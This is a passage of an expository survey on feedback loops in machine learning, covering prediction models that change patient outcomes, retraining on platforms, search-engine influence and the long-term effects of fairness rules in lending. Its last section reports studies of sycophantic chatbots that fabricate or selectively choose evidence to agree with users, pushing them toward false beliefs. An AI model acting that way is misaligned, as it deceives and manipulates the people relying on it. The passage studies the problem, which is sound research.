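Because a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if, in every group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed outcomes.

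This conclusion needs two qualifications. If radiotherapy doesn't affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, a model that led doctors to stop it only for those patients would remain calibrated and still spare them the side effects. The proof also assumes that each group has its own score. If two kinds of patient share a score, one may gain while the other loses, and the model could remain calibrated even though outcomes have changed for both.

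In the radiotherapy example, calibration does fail. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent do. An attentive doctor would see that as a warning, but the standard response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which removes the warning. The new model predicts 20 per cent survival for these patients and 60 per cent for the others, the hospital makes the same decisions as before, and the predictions come true. The model is now stable, in the sense used in performative prediction. It is well calibrated and discriminates better than the original did before deployment, but 20 more patients in every 200 die within six months than under the old policy.

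The hospital could have found the harm by tracking survival instead of accuracy, though comparing survival over time can mislead if other things also change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to a random selection of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They argue that guidance from American and European drug regulators focuses too much on whether predictions remain accurate. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do have prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer that are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

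### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers only weak influence, and a large platform's influence may be strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that a standard technique can keep retraining from amplifying whatever such a platform's first model happened to favour. The result assumes that part of the outcome, the stable signal f*, does not depend on the model. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality. The model influences watch time because the platform gives prominence to videos with high predicted watch times.

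Write f(t) for the model in use at round t. The average outcome for a given video is

αf* + βf(t)

where α is the strength of the stable signal and β the strength of the model's influence. The developer picks the next prediction, a, to minimise the average of

(a − outcome)² + δa²

The added term δa² penalises large predictions, a technique known as regularisation. Its usual purpose is to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data. The expression is lowest where its slope, 2(a − average outcome) + 2δa, equals zero. That gives a = average outcome ÷ (1 + δ), and so

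f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

Setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the fixed point αf* / (1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from it by β / (1 + δ), so retraining converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A developer can always make δ large enough to meet this condition. This is consistent with Perdomo and colleagues' result, because the penalty makes the loss function curve more sharply, which lets retraining converge even when predictions have more influence on outcomes.

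In an invented example, people would watch video A for one minute and video B for two without any promotion, but the first model wrongly predicts four minutes for A and one for B. α is 1 and β is 1.5, so the platform's influence is strong.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 1 | B, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
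| 3 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 28.4 | 21.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Without the penalty, predictions grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead. With it, the better video overtakes in the fourth round, and the final predictions are proportional to quality. But they are only half the actual long-run watch times, which are four minutes for A and eight for B. Hardt states that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning the ranking of the alternatives, but not the absolute numbers.

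Platforms that need only rankings can instead rescale all predictions to the same overall size after each round, which works for positive influence of any strength. Either way, convergence may be slow. Hardt imagines a platform on which clicks are 90 per cent due to display and 10 per cent due to quality. If each round leaves nine tenths of the error from the round before, removing 90 per cent of the original error takes 22 rounds, and users see bad rankings in the meantime.

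A more serious problem arises when promotion affects some items more than others. Hardt's equations cover this case and still converge, but the ranking need not follow quality. With δ still at 1, a sensational video with a quality of 1 and a β of 1.7 reaches a final prediction of 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3, while a thoughtful one with a quality of 2 and a β of 1.2 reaches 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. The sensational video therefore permanently ranks higher.

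The proof also doesn't require the stable signal to be good for people. "Quality" here means whatever would keep them watching without promotion, which may be outrage or a compulsion. The theorem still holds if the signal changes over time, provided the influence stays within bounds. If years of recommendations change what people enjoy, the model will follow their new tastes just as closely. Convergence means that the predictions stop changing or track a moving target, and neither shows whether viewers are better off.

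Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Let P* be the distribution of fresh, high-quality text, P(t) the distribution the current model produces, and λ the share of the next training set that the model generated:

P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t)

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fresh text by λ, the synthetic share of the data. Even if 90 per cent of the data is synthetic, the gap halves in about seven rounds, but if all of it is synthetic, the model does not change.

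Convergence is slower if the developer keeps all the old data and adds to it. With the same 90 per cent synthetic share in each addition, the number of rounds has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap, because early mistakes stay in the pool. These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they leave out the sampling errors that can degrade real models in experiments. A model that converges to P* will also reproduce the errors in human writing.

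### How far a company can steer people

Whether these loops matter in practice depends on how strongly a given company can influence people. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power* (2022). For each change that a company could make to its algorithm, one asks how far the change would move each user's behaviour, and takes the average over users. Performative power is the largest such average:

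P = maximum over possible changes of the average distance between users' behaviour with and without the change

A company with no performative power can only learn from current data, while one with a lot of it can also gain by steering people's behaviour. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase it, and competition between two perfectly interchangeable services reduces it to zero. The measured effect of any single change a company could make sets a lower limit on P, even though nobody can test every possible change.

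Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt obtained such a limit for Google's search engine in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them, and 85 people used it between September 2023 and January 2024. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, and moving it down two places cut the share by more than half. On searches where Google also showed a box of shopping offers, the lower position, the box and advertisements together reduced the result's clicks by 66 per cent.

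Whichever result the extension put on top received the most clicks. If a search engine learned only from clicks, its data would therefore support almost any of these rankings, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them as close to performatively stable. Google's original first result attracted more clicks in the top position than other results did there, which is some sign that clicks also depended on the result itself.

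The experiment was a response to a European antitrust case in which Google had demoted rival price-comparison sites. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate that Google could redirect about 30 per cent of such a site's traffic, assuming that the site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those while it ranks in the top two. The estimate depends as much on these assumed shares as on the measured effect. The researchers had also approached the volunteers personally, and these volunteers may not search as other people do.

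*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) estimates how AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google now places above many search results, affected the discussion site Reddit. Google lets the summaries draw on Reddit communities that are safe for work but not on the others. Daily comments in the eligible communities rose by 12.0 per cent relative to the excluded ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 per cent. When Google later introduced AI Mode, which lets people converse with the summary, most of the gain disappeared for content based on personal experience. The estimate assumes that the two kinds of community would otherwise have followed similar trends. If so, Google's design choices first raised and then lowered activity on Reddit.

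Other sites may have fared differently. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1 per cent of visits. They also clicked less and ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview than on pages without one. This difference does not measure performative power, because Google may show overviews mainly for questions that a short answer settles.

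Performative power measures only the size of a change, so a ranking that moves everyone towards better choices counts the same as one that moves them equally far towards worse ones. Telling them apart requires a measure of what is good for the user. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, obtained one by eliciting people's preferences before showing them personalised recommendations. When the algorithm optimised only for the user's own utility, people chose options with a higher expected value to them. This method works as long as preferences don't change during the experiment. Over months of use, the recommendations may change them, and a measure taken at the start would then no longer show whether the user had benefited.

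## Theory of fairness rules that are met at each decision and leave a group worse off

A lender that checks only whether it treats two groups alike can fail to notice that one of them is worse off, just as a hospital that tracks only its model's accuracy can fail to notice that more patients are dying. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that a bank can lower a group's average credit score by fully complying with a common fairness rule meant to help that group.

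They compared three lending policies. Under the simplest, the bank just maximises profit. Under demographic parity it maximises profit but must lend to the same share of each group, and under equality of opportunity it must lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. Nobody can check either rule on a single loan, because both compare groups. But an auditor can check them on one round of lending without knowing what happens to the borrowers afterwards. (Equality of opportunity also takes some estimation, since nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

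### The lending model

Every applicant has a credit score x. Write π(x) for the share of a group with that score, τ(x) for the chance that the bank lends to someone with it, and ρ(x) for the chance that such a person repays. Repaying raises a borrower's score by c₊ points and defaulting lowers it by c₋, so the expected change for a borrower is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) − c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

Applicants whom the bank refuses keep their scores. The group's mean score therefore changes by

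Δμ = the sum over all scores of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

In a hypothetical group of 100 loan applicants, 20 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30 have a 0.7 chance and 50 have a 0.5 chance. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The average change is a gain of 52.5 points for applicants with a 0.9 chance, a gain of 7.5 for those with a 0.7 chance and a loss of 37.5 for those with a 0.5 chance.

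The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects to profit only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 0.8. With no fairness rule, it lends to the group's top 20 members, and the group's mean rises by 10.5 points. Parity may require it to lend to more of the group.

| Loans to the group | Lowest repayment chance accepted | Change in the group's mean score | Bank's profit from the group |
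|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 50 | 0.7 | +12.75 | −5 |
| 80 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | −6 | −80 |

Increasing the number of loans from 20 to 50 helps the group and costs the bank 15 units. Going to 80 removes most of the gain, and lending to everybody leaves the group worse off than if the bank had lent to nobody. The damage comes from loans that people cannot repay, and each of those loans counts towards compliance.

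Liu and colleagues plot Δμ against the share of the group that gets loans and call the result the outcome curve. The bank lends from the highest score down, so each extra loan goes to someone no more likely to repay than the previous borrower. The slope of the curve is Δ(x) for the next person in line, so once the curve starts to fall, it never rises again.

In the example the curve peaks at 50 loans. Between 20 and 56 loans, the group does better than it would under a bank that only maximised profit. Between 56 and 84 it still gains, but less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 84 the mean falls, which they call active harm. At 80 loans the mean is still up by 1.5 points, but the 30 borrowers with even odds have each lost 37.5 points on average.

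### Where each rule puts the bank

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from should also raise the borrower's score. This is plausible because a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults and earns only the interest when the borrower repays, so it has reason to lend cautiously. Under this assumption, they prove that a bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm. By contrast, either fairness rule can put the group almost anywhere on the curve.

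The result depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. Suppose the other group has 200 applicants, 80 per cent of them with a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest with a 0.5 chance. Under parity, raising the lending rate by one percentage point means two more loans to that group, which together earn the bank 1 unit, and one more loan to the first group. That one loan loses 0.5 units until the first group has 50 loans, and 1.5 units after that. The bank therefore stops at 50 loans to the first group, which happens to be where the outcome curve peaks.

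If the other group has 900 applicants with the same mix, each extra percentage point of lending there earns the bank 4.5 units. That more than covers the loss of 1.5 in the first group, so the bank raises its lending rate to 80 per cent. If all 900 had a 0.9 chance of repaying, the bank would lend to everyone in both groups, and the first group's mean would fall by 6 points. The smaller the protected group, the less its defaults matter to the bank, and the more the bank will over-lend to it to keep lending to the majority.

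Equality of opportunity is often the more cautious rule. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which it raises the group's mean score where parity lowers it, for instance when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower. They also found cases where the reverse happens, and the example with 900 applicants is close to one. The bank lends to 88 per cent of the people in the larger group who would repay. To match that rate in the smaller group, where many of those who would repay are in the bottom band, it has to make about 84 loans, which is right at the threshold of active harm and more than the 80 that parity required.

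Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the group it protects, which parity never does if that group starts with the lower lending rate. Suppose 20 people in the protected group have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 80 have a 0.05 chance. Without any rule, the bank lends to the 20 and so reaches 82 per cent of those who would repay. The other group is the same size, but half have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.7 chance. The bank lends only to the 50 with the higher chance, and so reaches 56 per cent of those who would repay. The cheapest way to equalise these shares is to refuse some of the 20. The bank cuts its loans to the protected group from 20 to about 14, and the group gains 7.2 points instead of 10.5.

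### The test on 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues tried the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. They took the distribution of scores and the repayment rates from the data, but assumed the gain of 75 points, the loss of 150 and the bank's profit on each loan.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity led it to lend so much that the average score of Black borrowers fell. Equality of opportunity and pure profit-seeking had similar effects on that group, and neither lowered its average. When a default cost ten times as much, no policy lowered the group's average, because the bank lent more cautiously under all of them. Over-lending could therefore happen with realistic scores, but whether it does depends on costs that the researchers chose.

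The model also treats a refusal as harmless, so it leaves out what people lose when they cannot get credit to move house or train for a job. Liu and colleagues point out that wrongful refusals still appear indirectly in the model, as a growing gap between the groups. A credit score is also an imperfect measure of welfare, since a borrower may reasonably accept a lower score in exchange for something the loan paid for.

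### When the bank underestimates a group

The examples so far assume that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. If it systematically underestimates one group, the case for fairness rules gets stronger. Suppose the bank in the first example wrongly believes that its 20 best applicants have a 0.75 chance. It then lends to none of the 100, and the group's mean does not change. Any rule that leads it to make between 1 and 83 loans, starting with those 20, leaves the group better off than the bank's own choice would. With accurate estimates, only rules that led to between 21 and 55 loans did so.

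Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, underestimating a group's scores lowers its lending rate under both profit-seeking and parity. It also lowers the rate under equality of opportunity if the errors make the bank underestimate how many good borrowers it is reaching. Because the bank starts from a lower rate, it can increase lending more before it does harm. An argument against parity that relies on the bank's own estimates of who will repay therefore depends on those estimates being fair, and the two sides often disagree about whether they are.

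### Equal every year, unequal overall

Liu and colleagues follow borrowers for only one step. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated the lending problem over many rounds, letting people return for further loans after their scores had changed. One of their findings, described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), is that a bank can satisfy equality of opportunity at every step and still violate it over the whole period.

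Suppose a bank lends to 80 per cent of those who would repay in each group in a good year, and to 40 per cent in a bad one. Group A has 100 applicants who would repay in the good year and 400 in the bad year, and group B has the reverse. Over the two years, the bank lends to 48 per cent of the applicants who would repay in group A and 72 per cent in group B. An annual audit would find no violation. The two-year figure isn't obviously the right one to judge by, since the bank lent to both groups at the same rate each year. But if the bank's earlier lending is the reason so many of group A apply in bad years, the annual figures leave out that effect.

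### Groups that leave

A group may also leave a service that works badly for it, like the non-native speakers whom a poor speech recogniser drives away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with one equation for each group:

users(t+1) = users(t) × share who stay + new arrivals

As the model's loss on a group rises, a smaller share of that group's users stay. After each round, the developer retrains the model on the remaining users to minimise average loss, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model.

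In their simplest example, a service must give everyone the same number. The right number is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. With equal groups, the best choice is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. This fixed point is fair but unstable. Suppose a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay each round, which is 37 per cent at a loss of 1. If one group is by chance 1 per cent above its usual size and the other 1 per cent below, the service's number moves slightly towards the larger group, more of that group stays, and the imbalance grows to about 1.1 per cent in the next round. It keeps growing until the service gives nearly the right number for one group and a very wrong one for the other.

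Anyone checking the first model would have found equal losses across the groups. In a simulated classification task, the groups also started out equal in size and accuracy, but standard retraining caused one group's accuracy to drop rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, a remedy that does not require the developer to know who belongs to which group. It trains the model for the worst reweighting of its data within a set limit, ignoring examples with low loss and giving extra weight to those with high loss. If the developer knows that the smallest group is at least a certain size, the method also limits that group's average loss. In the classification task it kept accuracy at about 80 per cent.

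Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on text completion with 1,000 paid online workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American or standard American English and then said whether they would keep using the system. The method raised the share who would stay from 70% to 85% in the African-American English condition and slightly lowered it in the standard American English condition. The later rounds were simulated from these answers, so the experiment measured what people said they would do after one short task, not whether they actually left. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans or college admissions, because the high-loss examples it protects may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination. Someone who feeds the system bad data could also be treated as a neglected minority.

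*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates a version of this loop in lending, in which applicants opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers.

### Whether acceptance helps people qualify

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) study how many people in each group end up qualified if a bank or college applies a rule indefinitely. Acceptance can give people resources and encouragement, which the researchers call the "leg-up" effect, but it can also make them less motivated to become or stay qualified.

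Suppose acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance of being qualified next time from 0.1 to 0.3, and a qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 0.7 to 0.9. The share of people who are qualified then settles at 75 per cent if the institution accepts everyone and at 25 per cent if it accepts nobody. If acceptance has the opposite effect, the two results swap.

In the theorems, too, the effect of a fairness rule depends on how people respond to decisions. For two groups whose scores reflect qualification equally well but who respond differently to decisions, parity and equality of opportunity never widen the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates, and never narrow it if the loss of motivation dominates. Some groups whose scores reflect qualification differently would reach equality without any rule, and imposing either rule on them creates a gap. Mouzannar, Ohannessian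 and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, had already found that parity can prevent groups from reaching equality on their own, or leave them less qualified in the long run. They also identified conditions under which parity brings equality and improves every group.

Zhang and colleagues simulated lending from the same 2003 credit data and found that parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equality of opportunity did. Liu and colleagues had found parity to be the harmful rule. The results conflict because the two models make different assumptions about how a loan affects the borrower. In Liu and colleagues' model, a weak borrower who gets a loan will probably end up with a lower score, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model, getting a loan makes everyone more likely to repay next time. Zhang and colleagues base their assumption on studies of lending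 combined with training and good leadership. Neither team had data that followed the same borrowers from one loan to the next, so we can't tell from the credit scores which assumption is right.

The theorems also assume that the institution knows exactly how likely someone with a given score is to be qualified, that it maximises its immediate gain every time, and that people's responses never change. The comparisons between rules assume only one long-run outcome as well. In some simulations based on American reoffending data, the rates kept swinging back and forth and never settled.

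Groups that become equal may not stay equal. In the model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone repeatedly pushes two equally placed groups apart before they come together again, and a very small advantage from network effects can make the separation permanent. A regulator who stopped checking after a year in which the groups were equal would miss any later separation.

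### When the fairer policy wins for both sides

Much of this work starts from a fairness rule and looks for delayed harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) instead examines when a lending policy that looks too generous on today's data turns out better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group.

The bank described earlier earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects no profit today from an applicant with exactly a 0.8 chance of repaying. In this example, repaying would raise her chance to 0.9 and defaulting would lower it to 0.5. If she repays, the bank can expect to earn 0.5 units on her next loan. If she defaults, it refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Lending to her today is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units in the next round, while refusing her is worth nothing. Lending to someone slightly below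 0.8 costs the bank a little now and brings in almost 0.4 units later, so a bank that looks only at current data requires too high a chance of repayment.

The theorem compares policies that put different weights on fairness and on the lender's loss. Each policy is the best available for its weight on the original data, and Valdrighi and colleagues then evaluate it on the population it produces (D(θ) in performative prediction). They use what they call a Rawlsian measure of fairness, which is how well the worst-off group fares. Suppose a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point would bring the lender a smaller loss after receiving a loan than after being refused. Then for every policy that puts too little weight on fairness, some fairer policy does at least as well on both measures and better on one. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, the condition holds whenever repaying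 raises scores. When fairness means refusing few creditworthy people, the theorem also requires that a refusal damage an applicant's prospects no more than a default does.

They tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the 2003 credit data, where a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points. When repaying raised the score by 75 points, a fairer policy did better than any policy with a fairness weight below 0.19. At a weight of 0.19, the lender lowered its threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and kept the same threshold for white applicants. When repaying raised the score by 150 points, the threshold for Black applicants fell to about 550.

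This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' model. A loan raises a borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment is above two thirds, but the bank in the example lends only above 0.8. More lending between those two figures helps the group, and just below 0.8 it can also help the bank. Parity harms the group when it pushes lending below two thirds, which a mild preference for fairness doesn't do. The effect also depends on which kind of fairness is used. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead aimed to equalise the two groups' refusal rates, which is what parity requires, the lender did so partly by refusing more white applicants, and its loss was lowest when fairness had no weight.

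The result counts the lender's loss only after scores have changed, so it leaves out the cost of the extra loans in the round when the lender makes them. That cost is close to zero near the break-even point, but it may not be for a threshold 75 or 100 points lower. The analysis also covers only one round of changes.

A gain for the lender also doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which loans could only lower scores, and judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy but improved accuracy, because the lender could then correctly refuse many of those who had defaulted. The radiotherapy model also became more accurate because it had made patients' prospects worse.

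### Aiming at the outcome directly

A lender concerned with how a group fares later could target that outcome directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on lost profit. The lender would make loans until it reached either the peak of the outcome curve or the profit limit, whichever came first. In the 100-applicant example, the bank would make 50 loans with no limit. If it could give up only 5 units of profit, it would make 30, and the mean would rise by 11.25 points. This lending rate does not depend on the rate in the other group, so the size of the majority can no longer push the bank into over-lending.

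A lender can also change what happens after a decision, for example by helping with repayments. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the long-run outcome is unique, making people more likely to become or stay qualified, whether they were accepted or refused, raises the qualified share of their group. This is one of the few results in the field that doesn't reverse when the assumed effect of acceptance is reversed.

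Other methods plan over many rounds. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) computes a policy that brings two groups' loan and repayment rates close together in the long run, but in its simulation on credit data, the rates differ widely for the first 20 steps. If a step is a year, most applicants in the worse-off group would experience only this unfair period.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which people apply less often if the bank keeps refusing their group. Policies that aimed at equal wealth closed the gap between men and women while keeping two thirds of the maximum profit. Under equality of opportunity, 15 to 26 per cent of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. But generous policies may look safer in this simulator than they are, because defaulting does not harm borrowers,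 so the over-lending that Liu and colleagues warned about cannot hurt them.

All these methods require knowing how people change after each decision, including decisions the lender has never tried. *FairSense* (2025), a simulation tool for loans, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, takes its assumptions from earlier studies and states that its results are only as valid as those assumptions. Small details of such assumptions can matter. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a rule meant to give refused applicants in each group an equal chance of improving enough to be accepted. Its simulations assume that people just below the threshold improve more than those far below it. In one example where refused applicants improved less than in the original set-up, the proposed rule still narrowed the gap between groups, but several rival rules widened it.

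Lenders cannot get this knowledge from ordinary lending records. Palit and colleagues point out that credit datasets are usually snapshots under a single lending policy, with no record of how the same people fared under another. If a group stops applying, the lender learns nothing more about it. Testing policies that might harm a protected group would be hard to defend ethically and could break fair-lending law. Many of the policies in these models use a separate threshold for each group, which may itself be illegal.

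A bank could lend to a random sample of applicants just below its threshold, where each loan costs it little, and follow their scores for a few years. It would learn which way the outcome curve slopes near its current lending rate, but much less about where active harm begins. In the 100-applicant example, active harm begins at 84 loans, while the bank by itself would make 20.

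## Mathematical models of users whose beliefs drift on true answers

Nobody keeps a record of what a chatbot's user believes, so researchers who want to know how beliefs change over a long conversation have turned to mathematical models. In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum published one in which a sycophantic chatbot can make a perfectly rational person almost certain of a falsehood, even if everything the chatbot says is true. They wanted to explain reports of people who had come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

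### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Suppose a woman wonders whether a supplement improves sleep. It doesn't, and 60 per cent of studies correctly find no benefit, while 40 per cent find one by chance. If the supplement worked, the percentages would be the other way round. (The supplement is only an illustration, but the percentages are the model's.) Each round of the conversation has four steps:

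1. The user states a view, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent confident that the supplement works, she says so in 70 per cent of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks at two new studies, which she cannot see.
3. It tells her one result. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the reply that most strengthens the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two studies at random and reports it honestly.
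4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence.

A positive study is 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each one she hears of multiplies her odds that it works by 1.5. A negative study divides them by 1.5. She starts at even odds, and if she trusts the chatbot, she becomes 99 per cent confident once she has heard of 12 more positive studies than negative ones.

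Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting, and counted a "catastrophic spiral" whenever the user became 99 per cent confident of the falsehood. They compared two chatbots and two users. The fabricating chatbot may invent a result, while the factual one must report one of its two true results. The naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user knows that it may be sycophantic, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and updates her estimate during the conversation.

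| Chatbot | User | Where spirals are more common than with an impartial chatbot | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating | Naive | Every π above 0 | Rises to about half of conversations |
| Factual | Naive | π of 0.1 and above | Rises with π, but less |
| Fabricating | Informed | π from 0.1 to 0.5 | Much lower, and falls once π reaches 0.6 |
| Factual | Informed | π of 0.2 and above | Low, but rises with π |

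In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model with 50 rounds per conversation. With a fabricating chatbot, 44.5 per cent of naive users ended up deluded at a π of 0.8, and 50.6 per cent at a π of 1. A figure of about half makes sense because a chatbot that always invents support for whatever the user says ignores the truth, so the user is equally likely to settle on either belief.

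Requiring the chatbot to be factual protects naive users, but Chandra and colleagues found that informed users spiral more often with the factual chatbot than with the fabricating one. They suspect that selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication. A fabricating chatbot with a high π agrees with nearly everything, so informed users soon recognize it as sycophantic. A factual one has to disagree whenever both of its studies contradict the user, which makes it look honest.

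### How true answers mislead

The figures below are calculated from the model, not taken from the simulations. Suppose a naive user talks to a factual chatbot with a π of 1. When she says that the supplement works, the chatbot can support her if at least one of its two studies is positive, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she says that it doesn't work, she hears of a positive study only if both are positive, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. An impartial chatbot would report a positive study 40 per cent of the time, whatever she said.

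If her confidence in the falsehood is q, the probability that the next reply supports it is

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This exceeds one half when q is above 0.34 ÷ 0.48, or about 71 per cent. On average, the replies push her towards the truth when q is below that point and further into the falsehood when it is above.

When q is 50 per cent, the formula gives 40 per cent, the same as for an impartial chatbot. Someone who counted the positive studies in replies to undecided users would find nothing unusual. They would see the bias only by comparing each reply with what the user had just said.

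In this version of the model, the user starts out undecided, so she spirals only if she happens to hear enough misleading evidence. If she hears of three more positive studies than negative ones, her confidence in the falsehood rises to 77 per cent, past the turning point. In a conversation of unlimited length, she has about a 15 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8 per cent if the chatbot is impartial. Sycophancy slightly helps the other 85 per cent of users, who settle on the truth faster than they would with an impartial chatbot because, once they lean towards the truth, the sycophantic chatbot selects evidence for it.

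When π is below about 42 per cent, the factual chatbot's replies point towards the truth on average, even for a user who is almost certain of the falsehood. Spirals still happen, but only through long runs of bad luck, and sycophancy makes those runs more likely.

All these replies follow the rule "say nothing false". A different output-level rule, "report both studies", would remove the problem in the model, because the chatbot could no longer choose which study to report. That rule is much harder to apply to real questions, where thousands of facts may be relevant and any answer has to leave most of them out.

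### What a user gains by knowing

Economists had already studied how far selected evidence can sway someone who knows about the selection. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report the findings truthfully. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, but still convicts all 60.

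If the judge understands the investigation, the prosecutor can decide how the judge's beliefs are spread across cases but cannot shift their average from the starting belief. Here the judge thinks guilt 50 per cent likely in 60 cases and impossible in 40, which averages to the starting 30 per cent.

The informed user is in a similar position, although the chatbot supports whatever she says rather than a fixed verdict. Because she understands its strategy and starts at even odds, she can be wrong only about one time in a hundred when she is 99 per cent sure. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral is therefore at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This limit does not apply to the naive user, because she is mistaken about where her evidence comes from.

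Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2 per cent of informed users became deluded at any sycophancy rate. This does not contradict the finding by Chandra and colleagues that informed users remain at risk, because Konigsberg ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting for these users, too few to detect small differences between very low rates. Such differences could still matter, since an extra 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people, but we can't tell from the model whether the real figure is anywhere near that.

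### How real people compare

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) presents a second model, along with an experiment. In the model, a user names a hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her examples drawn as if that hypothesis were true. She takes them for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis she happened to name, but the average belief across many such users does not change, so a survey that tracked only average opinion would miss the effect.

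In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another example. In one version, it chose examples that fitted both the true rule and the person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. Every example was accurate, but only 8.4 per cent of these participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guess. The share was lowest, at 5.9 per cent, when GPT-5.1 had no special instructions on which examples to choose. That version raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic.

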